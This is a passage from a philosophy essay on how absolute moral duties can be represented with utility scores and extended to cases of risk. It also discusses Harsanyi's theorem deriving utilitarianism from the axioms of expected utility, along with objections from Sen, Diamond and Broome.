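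1. At any level of security $r$, more welfare is better, so $u(r,1) > u(r,0)$. There is always a fraction between two different real numbers, so we can choose a fraction $q(r)$ between these two scores.
2. If $s$ is a higher level of security than $r$, then $u(s,0) > u(r,1)$, because security comes first. So $q(s) > q(r)$.
3. Every real number $r$ therefore has a different fraction $q(r)$.
4. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions. We can arrange all the fractions in a sequence with a first, a second and so on, but we can't do this with the real numbers.

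So no such score exists, because each level of security would need a separate stretch of the number line, and the line can't hold that many.

The proof needs security to vary continuously. An absolute ban usually only requires us to count violations, and then a score does exist. If $v$ is the number of violations, we can use

$$u = \frac{w}{1+|w|} - 2v$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of welfare can make up for the 2-point penalty for a violation. For example, 10 units of welfare with no violations score about 0.91, while a million units with one violation score about −1. A fixed penalty works in every menu here because the formula keeps all possible benefits within a limited range.

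There is also always a score if the number of outcomes is finite, since we can score each outcome by how many others rank below it. If there are infinitely many but we can list them as $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on, we can use

$$u(x) = \sum_{n:\, x_n \prec x} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

This sum includes ½ if $x_1$ ranks below $x$, ¼ if $x_2$ does, and so on. A higher-ranked outcome always scores more, because its sum includes every term in the lower outcome's sum, plus the term for the lower outcome itself.

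Debreu's result therefore excludes fewer moral theories than one might expect. Even in the continuous case, we can still maximise if we score each outcome with a pair of numbers, $(r, w)$, and compare pairs by $r$ first, using $w$ only to break ties.

A different drawback of the single-number scores is that they preserve the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose no violations are at stake, and we can have 10 units of welfare for certain or an even chance of 0 or 30. The gamble has more expected welfare, 15 units against 10. But under the formula with $v$, the certain option scores 0.91 and the gamble has an expected score of only 0.48. This caution about welfare is there only to keep benefits from outweighing violations, and we may have no moral reason to be so cautious when no violations are at stake.

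### A small chance of doing wrong

The obvious way to give a duty absolute priority under risk is to assign infinite disvalue to violating it, as S. Andrew Schroeder describes for lies in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. He notes that a non-consequentialist may reasonably find this hard to accept, because one person's lie now would have to be infinitely worse than someone else's very similar lie.

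Infinite disvalue also makes it impossible to distinguish small risks from large ones by expected value, because any nonzero fraction of infinity is still infinity. If killing a patient has infinite disvalue, a treatment with a 1% chance of killing her has the same expected value as one with a 99% chance.

Martin Smith describes a doctor who must choose among three drugs for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure it, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if we try to treat death as seriously as possible by giving it a value of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and a maximiser may choose any of them, including the most dangerous.

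Scoring each outcome with a list of numbers solves this problem. A death scores $(-1, 0)$ and a headache scores $(0, -1)$, and the expected value of each position is calculated separately. The drugs then score $(-0.2, 0)$, $(-0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.00000001, 0)$, so the safest drug ranks first.

But lists don't help with another of Smith's cases. Your friend has a headache, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with a one in 100 million chance of killing someone on the way. Driving scores $(-0.00000001, 0)$, which ranks below not driving, $(0, -1)$. So you mustn't drive, even if a million people have headaches.

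Huemer argues that any absolute duty leads to a choice about how much risk of breaking it to allow. If even the smallest chance of breaking the duty makes an act wrong, the duty may forbid almost everything, since anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten. If the duty applies only when you are completely certain that an act would break it, it will almost never apply.

Some absolutists may hope to avoid this by forbidding only intentional harm to innocent people. A pilot who bombs a military target can't be sure that there are no civilians inside, but he may be sure that he doesn't intend to kill any. Huemer replies that someone can intend to kill a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Absolutists would still have to say how likely the person must be to be innocent before killing him becomes absolutely wrong.

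### Two permitted risks

The natural compromise is to set a threshold. We could treat the duty as absolute when the chance of breaking it is above 5%, but let good enough results justify a smaller risk.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue against thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Huemer reports that they use the case of a skier who is endangering several other people, perhaps by accident. Suppose two such skiers are on different slopes, and the only way to save the people below each skier is to shoot that skier. Suppose also that killing someone who is endangering others by accident is absolutely wrong, though Huemer points out that many absolutists would disagree. Each skier has an independent 4% chance of endangering people by accident.

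With a 5% threshold, you may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is endangering people by accident is

$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.96 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84%, which is above the threshold. So you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both.

In some ordinary cases, two permissible acts are wrong together. Huemer imagines a bomb that is safe if you cut either of two wires but explodes if you cut both. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is acting on purpose, whereas cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other. Huemer therefore proposes that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it is right to do both.

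Someone who maximises a single score over combinations of acts can't violate this principle. If each act is worth doing whether or not you do the other, adding it never lowers the score, so doing both scores at least as high as doing only one or neither. The threshold causes trouble because we apply it to each act separately and then again to the pair.

The same thing happens with goods that have absolute priority. Suppose that creating a masterpiece matters more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. You have $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. If each artist's chance of creating a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, you should fund neither when you consider the grants separately. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds may be above the threshold, in which case you should fund both when you consider the grants together.

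### Whose risk counts?

One reply is to apply the threshold only to a person's actions taken together. Shooting the second skier is then wrong if you have already shot the first. This removes the contradiction, but Huemer argues that it would make criminal courts impossible. Even if a court convicted people only when the chance of innocence was one in 20,000, the risk that it had convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5% after 1,026 convictions.

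If we counted only the risks that each juror has taken, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure next time, while a new juror at the same trial would need to be only 95% sure. It is hard to believe that a defendant's fate should depend on which other trials the jurors had served on.

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that if duties protect particular people, the threshold should apply to the risk that each person faces. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both. Similarly, a court system can be almost certain to punish somebody innocent without imposing a high risk on any particular innocent person. This seems a natural way to think about rights, because the two skiers have no joint right that their combined risk could violate.

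It doesn't fully solve the problem, since two 4% risks to the same person still combine to a 7.84% risk. Huemer also has a more serious objection. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier fighting in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Average number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
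| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Let a computer choose one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first tactic exceeds the threshold for any individual. So the soldier must not shoot the brother, but he may let the computer destroy a city. This is clearly the wrong way round. We could add a second rule against knowingly killing innocent people, even if we don't know which ones. But a similar rule about punishment would forbid courts, which the focus on individuals was supposed to allow.

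### Risks too small to count

Another approach is to keep the lists of numbers but ignore very small risks. Martin Smith and Chad Lee-Stronach both develop versions of this. If we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 50 million, the one in 100 million chance of killing somebody doesn't count, so you may drive to the pharmacy.

If we ignore very small chances, the result can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in 5 million, and we pick a pill at random from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking a poisonous pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore, but the chance of picking any particular poisonous pill is only one in 10 million, so we would ignore it. If we treat every pill as a separate outcome, including the harmless ones, we ignore every outcome and have nothing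 left to calculate with.

Similarly, Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* describes a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn. If she may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%, she can divide "the weather gets worse" into many precise changes in wind and temperature until each is unlikely enough to ignore. We can avoid this by applying the threshold to the total chance that an act breaks a duty. But then, as with the skiers, the verdict depends on whether we count two shots as one act or two.

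Martin Smith's solution is to measure risk in two ways. We still use probabilities to calculate expected values, but we decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive in a working car would need one, such as the driver suddenly losing consciousness. Picking a poisonous pill at random would not, however many harmless pills there were. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't make it more abnormal, so the firefighter's trick no longer works.

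This also helps with combined risks. On Smith's account, the possibility that at least one of two accidents happens is only as abnormal as the less abnormal accident. So if each accident is abnormal enough to ignore, the possibility that at least one happens is too.

But this account seems to allow too much when the numbers are large. If people make 10 billion drives, each with a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody, about 100 people will die. A transport minister shouldn't ignore those deaths just because each accident would need an explanation. The account may also forbid too much, because it wouldn't let you give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile in which one pill in a trillion is poisonous.

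### Smaller risks, smaller weights

Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If the certainty of breaking a duty has a finite weight $W$ against an act, then a probability $p$ of breaking it has weight $p \times W$. Each shot at a skier has a weight of $0.04W$ against it, and shooting both has a weight of $0.08W$ against it. If the lives saved justify each shot separately, they also justify both.

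$W$ can be very large, so rights can still outweigh benefits in all but extreme cases. But someone who accepts any risk of breaking a duty has to accept that a large enough benefit would justify breaking it for certain. If a 1% chance of breaking it is worth taking for 10 units of benefit, then $W$ is at most 1,000, and a certain violation is permissible for any benefit above 1,000 units.

Lazar defends multiplying by $p$, which he calls Linear Discounting, and thinks deontologists can accept it. If a small risk seems to matter more or less than $p \times W$, he suggests we should usually change the disvalue we assign to the violation, not how we use probabilities. For example, he thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person if you thought he was probably innocent than if you thought he was probably not, because you show him less respect.

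An absolutist could take this further and let the disvalue grow without limit as a violation becomes more certain. One formula that does this is

$$W(p) = \frac{c}{1-p}$$

where $c$ is a fixed number. A 1% chance of a violation then has a cost of about $0.01c$, but a 99% chance has a cost of $99c$. Once a violation is certain, no benefit can justify it, yet small risks remain acceptable. The skiers still cause a little trouble, since each shot has a cost of about $0.042c$ and a combined 7.84% risk has a cost of $0.085c$, slightly more than the sum. But here a benefit must fall within a narrow range for the verdicts to conflict, whereas a threshold can forbid the second shot however many people it would save.

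Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead defend absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory in *Axiological absolutism and risk* (2019). Martin Smith describes one way to do this, which is to count each extra headache as less bad than the one before. If one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, no number of headaches reaches −2. We can then give a death any value of −2 or below.

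If we set the value of a death at −1,000,000, a one in 100 million risk of death lowers expected value by only 0.01, so you can drive to the pharmacy. But curing any number of headaches could not justify a risk above two in a million. This method therefore produces something like a threshold without our having to add one. Smith objects that it gives unequal weight to different people's wellbeing. Curing your friend's headache would be worth half as much if one other person had a headache too, and almost nothing if a thousand others did.

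Another way to protect a duty is to say that we can't compare it with benefits at all. Lazar thinks this would leave us unable to make almost any risky decision. If we can't compare killing an innocent person with saving a beautiful national park, he argues, we can't compare even a tiny chance of killing someone with saving the park. This doesn't follow if the comparison is only vague. Suppose that killing someone is somewhere between half as bad and a thousand times as bad as losing the park. We can't say which is worse, but a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone is at most a tenth as bad as losing the park. Lazar might call this a rough comparison, which he allows.

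### Using a score without believing it

Lazar consequentialized his own theory in 2017 only to apply decision theory to it. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele had suggested this approach in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it pragmatic consequentializing. We use the theory's verdicts in cases of certainty to construct a score, then use expected values to work out what the theory requires under risk.

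Pragmatic consequentializers can agree that the score is a gimmick. Colyvan and his colleagues accept that it may misrepresent, or at least hide, the reasons behind the theory's verdicts.

Verdicts about cases of certainty may not determine how large a penalty to assign to violating an absolute duty. Suppose that no violation would bring more than 90 extra units of benefit. Penalties of 91 and 9,000 units would then both rule out every certain violation. Now consider an act with a 1% chance of a violation and an extra benefit of 10 units. The expected penalty is 0.91 units under the smaller penalty, which makes the act permissible, and 90 units under the larger one, which makes it wrong. Decision theory doesn't determine which penalty represents the original duty.

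We could use judgements about risk to decide how much weight to give a violation. Lazar thinks these are often as reliable as our judgements about cases where the outcome is certain. For example, it would clearly be wrong for the firefighter to start the burn if she thought the wind would probably change. If we think a 1% chance of a violation is justified by 10 units of benefit but not by 5, the weight must be between 500 and 1,000 units. We can then use that weight in cases that we find harder to judge, but we have to make some moral judgements about risk before we can calculate it.

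Lazar also criticises Colyvan and his colleagues for assuming orthodox decision theory without arguing for it, and for leaving out permissions to do less than the best. In the case of the two painkillers, we could permit both keeping them and giving them away by scoring the two options equally. But if the strangers' pain were slightly worse, giving the painkillers away would score higher, and maximising would wrongly require it. Lazar therefore keeps expected values but rejects the rule that people must always maximise them.

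### Are the duties to blame?

Some of these problems arise only from scoring each option with a single number. A lexical order may be impossible to represent with real-valued scores, and giving a violation infinite disvalue makes a small risk of it as bad as a large one. Scoring options with lists of numbers, compared entry by entry, avoids both problems. An absolutist shouldn't change her mind about promises just because a single number represents her view poorly.

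The argument that accepting a small risk limits the duty is less clear-cut, because it depends on Linear Discounting. An absolutist can reject that assumption, or let the disvalue of a violation depend on its probability. Lazar himself admits that Linear Discounting is surprisingly hard to justify.

The problem of the courts arises with almost no mathematics. We think courts should convict people on very strong evidence, and we know that if they convict enough people, some will be innocent. An absolute duty to avoid every risk of punishing the innocent would rule out courts, whatever we think about scores. So the main difficulty is extending absolute duties to cover risks.

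Anscombe's duty may not need to extend that far. She held that nobody may punish a person they know to be innocent, and a judge who convicts on strong evidence doesn't know that the defendant is innocent, even if she knows that she will sometimes be wrong. The duty could remain absolute in the cases it covers, while finite weights applied to everything else. But if knowledge doesn't require complete certainty, there must be some point at which the judge's suspicion that a defendant is innocent becomes knowledge. It would be strange if a large enough benefit could justify convicting him just before that point, but no benefit could justify it just after.

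None of this favours consequentialism over deontology. Parfit's view about Mozart and Anscombe's view about punishment both require the same choice between tiny chances and thresholds. Ross's duties can always be outweighed, so he can discount them for risk just as easily as Bentham can discount pleasure.

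## Do the axioms of expected utility lead to utilitarianism?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the standard theory of choice under risk to argue for utilitarianism, even though multiplying by probabilities looks neutral between moral theories, since Ross can do it as easily as Bentham. Economists had largely stopped adding up people's welfare by then, and Harsanyi opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by admitting that the old idea of a sum of comparable utilities had not survived criticism. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with whatever formula suited a person's own value judgements. Harsanyi proved that if we accept the theory of choice under risk and one modest principle about agreement, the formula has to be a sum.

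### Four axioms for ranking prospects

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can reproduce a ranking of prospects by calculating expected values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for this, which also need some rules for simplifying gambles whose prizes are further gambles:

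- Completeness: we can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: the comparisons are consistent with each other, in the sense that Brown required of a ranking of outcomes.
- Independence: if prospect A is better than prospect B, then a 30% chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than a 30% chance of B, with C otherwise. The same is true for any other chance above zero.
- Continuity: when A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

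If a ranking satisfies all four, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that a prospect ranks higher exactly when its expected utility is higher. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the apple's utility is 0.7. If we had chosen 50 for the banana and 20 for the coconut, the apple's utility would be 41, which is still 70% of the way from the coconut's utility to the banana's.

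### Why the moral ranking has to add

Harsanyi applied the axioms to each person's own ranking of prospects and also to the moral ranking. He linked the two with the principle that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are morally equally good. From this he derived a weighted sum. If $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$, the moral utility of an outcome $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + b$$

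where the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ are fixed numbers.

The proof is fairly short for two people. Suppose Bob also likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. Write $M(x,y)$ for the moral utility of giving $x$ to Ann and $y$ to Bob, and set it to 0 when both get coconuts. Now compare two prospects that depend on a coin toss.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
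| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both prospects, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent, so the prospects are morally equal and have the same expected moral utility:

$$\tfrac12 M(\text{apple},\text{strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 M(\text{apple},\text{coconut}) + \tfrac12 M(\text{coconut},\text{strawberry})$$

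Doubling both sides shows that the moral utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

We still have to connect Ann's part with her own utility. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of a banana, and Bob doesn't care, so $M(\text{apple},\text{coconut})$ is 0.7 times $M(\text{banana},\text{coconut})$. We multiply by the same $M(\text{banana},\text{coconut})$ whatever Ann gets in place of the apple, so it is her weight. The same reasoning gives Bob a weight, which completes the weighted sum.

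The assumptions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. We can rule this out by also assuming that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Economists call this stronger principle ex-ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means that we judge before we know how things turn out. The proof also assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi didn't state this assumption in 1955, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Michael Resnik with pointing it out. We can do without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

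The weights don't have to be equal either. Since the unit of Bob's utility scale is arbitrary, tripling all his utilities would turn a weight of 3 into a weight of 1. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales are meaningful.

The usual further assumption is impartiality, which requires us to compare levels of welfare between people. If two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. So it makes no difference whether Ann is at level $w$ and Bob at level $v$, or the other way round:

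$$u_{\text{Ann}}(w) + u_{\text{Bob}}(v) = u_{\text{Ann}}(v) + u_{\text{Bob}}(w)$$

Rearranging this shows that, with the weights built in, $u_{\text{Ann}} - u_{\text{Bob}}$ is the same at every level. A constant difference never affects a comparison between outcomes, so we can use one scale for everybody and add without weights.

### A second scale for the same preferences

Sen objected that even an unweighted sum of these utilities need not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark later stated this more formally. Suppose Ann's life could go badly, moderately well or very well, and she is indifferent between the moderate life and an even chance of the other two.

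| Ann's life | Utility | Utility squared |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 25 |
| Very good | 10 | 100 |

The last column puts the three lives in the same order. We can extend this scale to all of Ann's prospects by squaring each one's expected utility, and it still ranks them correctly. For example, an even chance of the bad life or the very good one gets $(\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 10)^2 = 25$, the same as the moderate life. Both scales therefore represent the same preferences. The utilities are more convenient because we can average them, but it doesn't follow that they measure how much welfare Ann has.

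Now suppose Bob's scales are the same, and compare two moderate lives with one very good life and one bad one. The utilities sum to 10 in both cases, so by Harsanyi's theorem they are equally good. But if welfare is the square of utility, the two moderate lives contain 50 units of welfare in total and the other two contain 100, so a utilitarian must prefer the very good life and the bad one. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Adding square roots of welfare gives the same ranking as the earlier formula for caring about distribution with $e = 0.5$, on which Mara should choose B rather than A.

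Harsanyi never quite settled whether these utilities are welfare, which a utilitarian needs to know. He replied that Sen would still use them to represent people's interests in the formula while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

The missing premise is Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when it has at least as much expected welfare for them. Broome admits that it looks implausible at first. It implies that an even chance of doubling Ann's welfare or reducing it to zero is just as good for her as keeping what she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. Given impartiality and Harsanyi's other premises, the correct attitude to risk in welfare must be the same for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical, favouring neither caution nor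 boldness. This seems a rather weak reason to gamble with all of someone's welfare, since everyone could also share a mildly cautious attitude.

### Does welfare come with a unit?

Broome's main reply, in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and later work, is that Sen assumes we already know what an amount of welfare is. We may know that one life is better than another without knowing how much better. Broome suggests using Bernoulli's Hypothesis to define the amounts. If an even chance of the bad life or the very good one is just as good for Ann as the moderate life, then on this definition the step from bad to moderate equals the step from moderate to very good, much as two weights are equal if they balance.

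Broome takes a similar view of comparisons between people. In an online comment, the philosopher Jake Nebel describes Broome's idea that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also fix which is larger. This makes it hard to state the common moral view that a small gain to a poor person can count for more than a larger gain to a rich one, because if the poor person's gain counts for more, it is apparently the larger gain.

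Hilary Greaves developed the point about amounts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), which compares welfare to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, and that Harsanyi made it precise without changing the subject. On this view, the dispute with Sen is a minor disagreement about the meaning of words.

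If welfare is happiness, we could instead fix its scale by counting the distinguishable steps between two levels, or by measuring whatever in the brain produces it. Greaves replies that a scale built from judgements about what is better for people must have some connection with how much things matter, whereas a count of steps might not. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the connection is the one we want.

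If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's conclusion can properly be called "utilitarianism", but it rules out fewer views than that name suggests. People who are very cautious about risks to their own wellbeing will have utilities that rise steeply at low levels of wellbeing. Maximising the sum of these utilities will favour the worse-off, as prioritarians wanted.

The theorem rules out having one attitude to risk and another to inequality. Suppose I think an even chance of 0 or 100 units of welfare is better for Ann than a certain 40, but that it is worse for Ann to have 100 and Bob 0 than for both to have 40. If I am also impartial between them, I can't satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, because my view about the gamble implies $u(0) + u(100) > 2u(40)$ and my view about the distribution implies the opposite. Yet the combination is easy to understand, because the chance of getting 100 can compensate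 Ann for the risk of getting 0, but Bob isn't compensated for having 0 when Ann gets 100.

One could reach this combination by giving priority to people with low utility, not just low welfare. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this Technical Prioritarianism and argues that the basic intuition about helping the worse-off does not support it. But the difference between Ann's luck and Bob's loss might support it.

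### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. They could have 6 units of utility each, or bet on the weather so that the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. Each expects 9 from the bet, so both prefer it, and by ex-ante Pareto it is better. But whatever the weather, the bet will leave them with less total utility, less equally shared.

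*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) discusses a theorem that the moral ranking can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle only if everyone assigns the same probability to every event. People rarely do, so Harsanyi's premises usually conflict unless we reinterpret them.

One way to avoid this problem is the ex-post approach, which applies the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. The bet is then no longer better just because two people with incompatible beliefs both like it. The argument for a sum also fails, because it applies the principle to Together and Apart, which are prospects rather than final outcomes.

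Broome objects that people's preferences about outcomes depend on their beliefs too. I may want to swim with friends, but not if I think I'm likely to get cramp, and cramp matters more if I think I might drown. He allows that preferences about whole possible worlds might avoid this regress, since nothing about such a world remains uncertain. Outcomes in this debate are usually whole worlds, so the ex-post approach seems to survive his objection.

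### Ann, Bob and the coin

The economist Peter Diamond made a different objection in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally strong claims to a single kidney, which is worth 1 unit of utility to either of them.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
| Toss for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |

On Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it are equally good. Many people think that tossing is better, because it gives Bob a chance. Ex-ante Pareto doesn't rank the two options, since Ann prefers to have the kidney for certain and Bob prefers the toss. But the view that tossing is better conflicts with Independence, which implies that if it makes no moral difference which of them gets the kidney, it makes no difference if we replace Ann with Bob when the coin lands tails.

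The tie isn't essential. If the kidney would do Ann slightly more good, say 1.01 units to Bob's 1, giving it to her scores 1.01 and tossing a coin scores 1.005. So a 1% difference would be enough to deny Bob any chance.

But Diamond's view has an awkward consequence if we describe outcomes only by who gets the kidney. Suppose we toss the coin and Ann wins. If tossing is better than giving her the kidney, we should toss again, and again after that. Obviously we should stop, and the natural reason is that Bob has already had his chance. But that reason makes giving Ann the kidney after a toss a different outcome from giving it to her without one.

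Broome replies that if Bob's claim entitles him to a chance, denying him one is unfair, and that we should include this unfairness in the outcome. He has said that his account of fair claims explains why lotteries are fair and that it gave him his view of equality in *Weighing Goods*. If denying Bob a chance lowers the value by 0.2 units, giving the kidney straight to Ann scores 0.8 and tossing a coin scores 1. The toss can't lead to the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney unfairly, so preferring the toss doesn't violate Independence. This lets Broome maintain in *The Coherence of Good*, a chapter of *Weighing Goods* (1991), that both what is good for each person and what is good overall satisfy the axioms.

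Harsanyi's theorem also requires the unfairness to be bad for somebody, presumably Bob. If it is bad without being bad for anyone, the moral ranking depends on something other than how people fare. Ex-ante Pareto would then imply that an unfair procedure was better if it gave everyone a tiny benefit.

Broome's move needs a limit on what can count as part of an outcome, as in the case of the polite guest and the last apple. Without a limit, nobody would ever have to violate Independence, and the axioms would have no content. Someone who preferred tossing a coin for the kidney on Tuesdays and giving it to Ann on Wednesdays could say that the day was part of the outcome. Broome therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Unfairness to Bob is such a difference, but the day of the week isn't.

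The axioms do have content, then, but we can apply them only after deciding which differences matter. A utilitarian who thinks procedures have no value in themselves must be indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a coin for it, while Broome need not be. Both can accept Independence, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

The reply also creates a technical problem, because the axioms cover every prospect we can construct from the outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to get the kidney by winning a fair toss. That prospect is impossible, since a toss she is certain to win isn't fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend free combinations of outcomes on the grounds that ethics can consider merely possible situations, but that defence doesn't cover impossible ones.

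Broome explored whether Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory might help. In their theory, each prospect keeps its actual probability, so we don't attach outcomes to arbitrary gambles. Their axioms are also weaker than Independence. Broome could still prove Harsanyi's theorem, but only with very stringent assumptions.

### Giving up expected utility

It turns out that much of Harsanyi's argument doesn't need the expected-utility axioms. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, use three premises instead:

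- Anteriority: if each person faces the same prospect in two situations, the situations are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone is certain to end up at the same level of welfare as everyone else, we should rank situations by how good the shared prospect is for one person.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if we swap people's places in one branch of a gamble and leave the other branch alone, the result is equally good.

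Suppose Ann has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 0. By Two-Stage Anonymity, this is as good as tossing a coin to decide which of them gets the 100. Each person then has an even chance of 100 or 0. By Anteriority, this toss is as good as one that gives both of them 100 or both 0. We can compare that with any other prospect in which both always get the same amount by asking which is better for one person. So to rank distributions of welfare, we only need to rank the prospects of someone who has an equal chance of being in each position. Harsanyi had used a similar idea in another theorem, about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone.

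We can rank one person's prospects however we like, and each ranking gives a moral view.

| How we rank one person's prospects | Axiom we give up | Resulting moral view |
|---|---|---|
| By expected welfare | None | Utilitarianism |
| By the chance of the worst result, then of the next worst | Continuity | Leximin, which puts the worst-off first and uses the next worst-off to break ties |
| By several scales, and only when they all agree | Completeness | Some distributions are incomparable |
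| By giving worse results extra weight | Independence | The worse-off get extra weight because of their position in the order |

In the last of these views, the welfare of people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option is better. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this with a score that squares the chance of reaching each level of welfare. If four people have 5, 0, 1 and 1 units, someone with an equal chance of being any of them has a ¾ chance of at least 1 unit and a ¼ chance of 4 more. The score is $(\tfrac34)^2 + 4 \times (\tfrac14)^2 = 0.81$, so it is better for all four to have 1 unit, which scores 1. But if the last two people have 0, then 5, 0, 0 and 0 scores 0.31, while 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 0.25. Whether it is better for the first two to have 5 and 0 or 1 each therefore depends on the welfare of the other two, which is the same either way.

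Harsanyi would have rejected this view. He accepted a principle called separability, on which unaffected people never make such a difference. Marcus Fleming had shown in 1952 that separability leads to a sum even without probabilities, given some technical assumptions and at least three people. We take a small gain to one person as the unit and count how many equally important gains everyone else has. But these counts need not measure welfare either, and without probabilities we can't use Bernoulli's Hypothesis to connect the counts with welfare.

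None of these variations helps Diamond. If we start with Ann getting the kidney and swap her with Bob only when the coin lands tails, Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the toss is just as good as giving the kidney to Ann. So he has to reject Two-Stage Anonymity, even if he has already given up expected utility.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's result to populations that may be infinite and preferences that may be discontinuous or incomplete. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to the weighted sum in Harsanyi's conclusion. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers people who can't rank every prospect, and identifies ways of combining their preferences that respect kinds of unanimity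 earlier rules did not respect.

### Which premise does each rival reject?

| Premise | Who rejects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | People who think some goods are incomparable | Keeping a painful promise is neither better nor worse than breaking it, nor equally good |
| Continuity | Absolutists and supporters of leximin | No number of cured headaches justifies any risk of killing someone |
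| Independence | Diamond, if outcomes include only who gets what | Tossing for the kidney is better than giving it to Ann |
| Ex-ante Pareto | People who value equal outcomes, and many deontologists | Together is better than Apart, though each person is indifferent |
| Impartiality | People who think we may favour those close to us | My child's welfare counts for more when I choose |
| Bernoulli's Hypothesis | Prioritarians who accept the other premises | 40 units each is better than 90 for one person and 0 for the other |

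The example for ex-ante Pareto comes from Harsanyi's proof. If Ann and Bob value their fruit equally, Together leaves them equally well off however the coin lands, while Apart always leaves one worse off than the other. An egalitarian can therefore reject the comparison that the proof uses to derive the sum.

A deontologist may reject ex-ante Pareto for another reason. Suppose you promised a dying friend that you would plant roses on his grave, but the money for the roses would do your neighbour a little good and nobody alive cares about them. If breaking the promise is worse for nobody, ex-ante Pareto ranks breaking it above keeping it. Someone who thinks a broken promise makes an outcome worse in itself has to disagree with that ranking.

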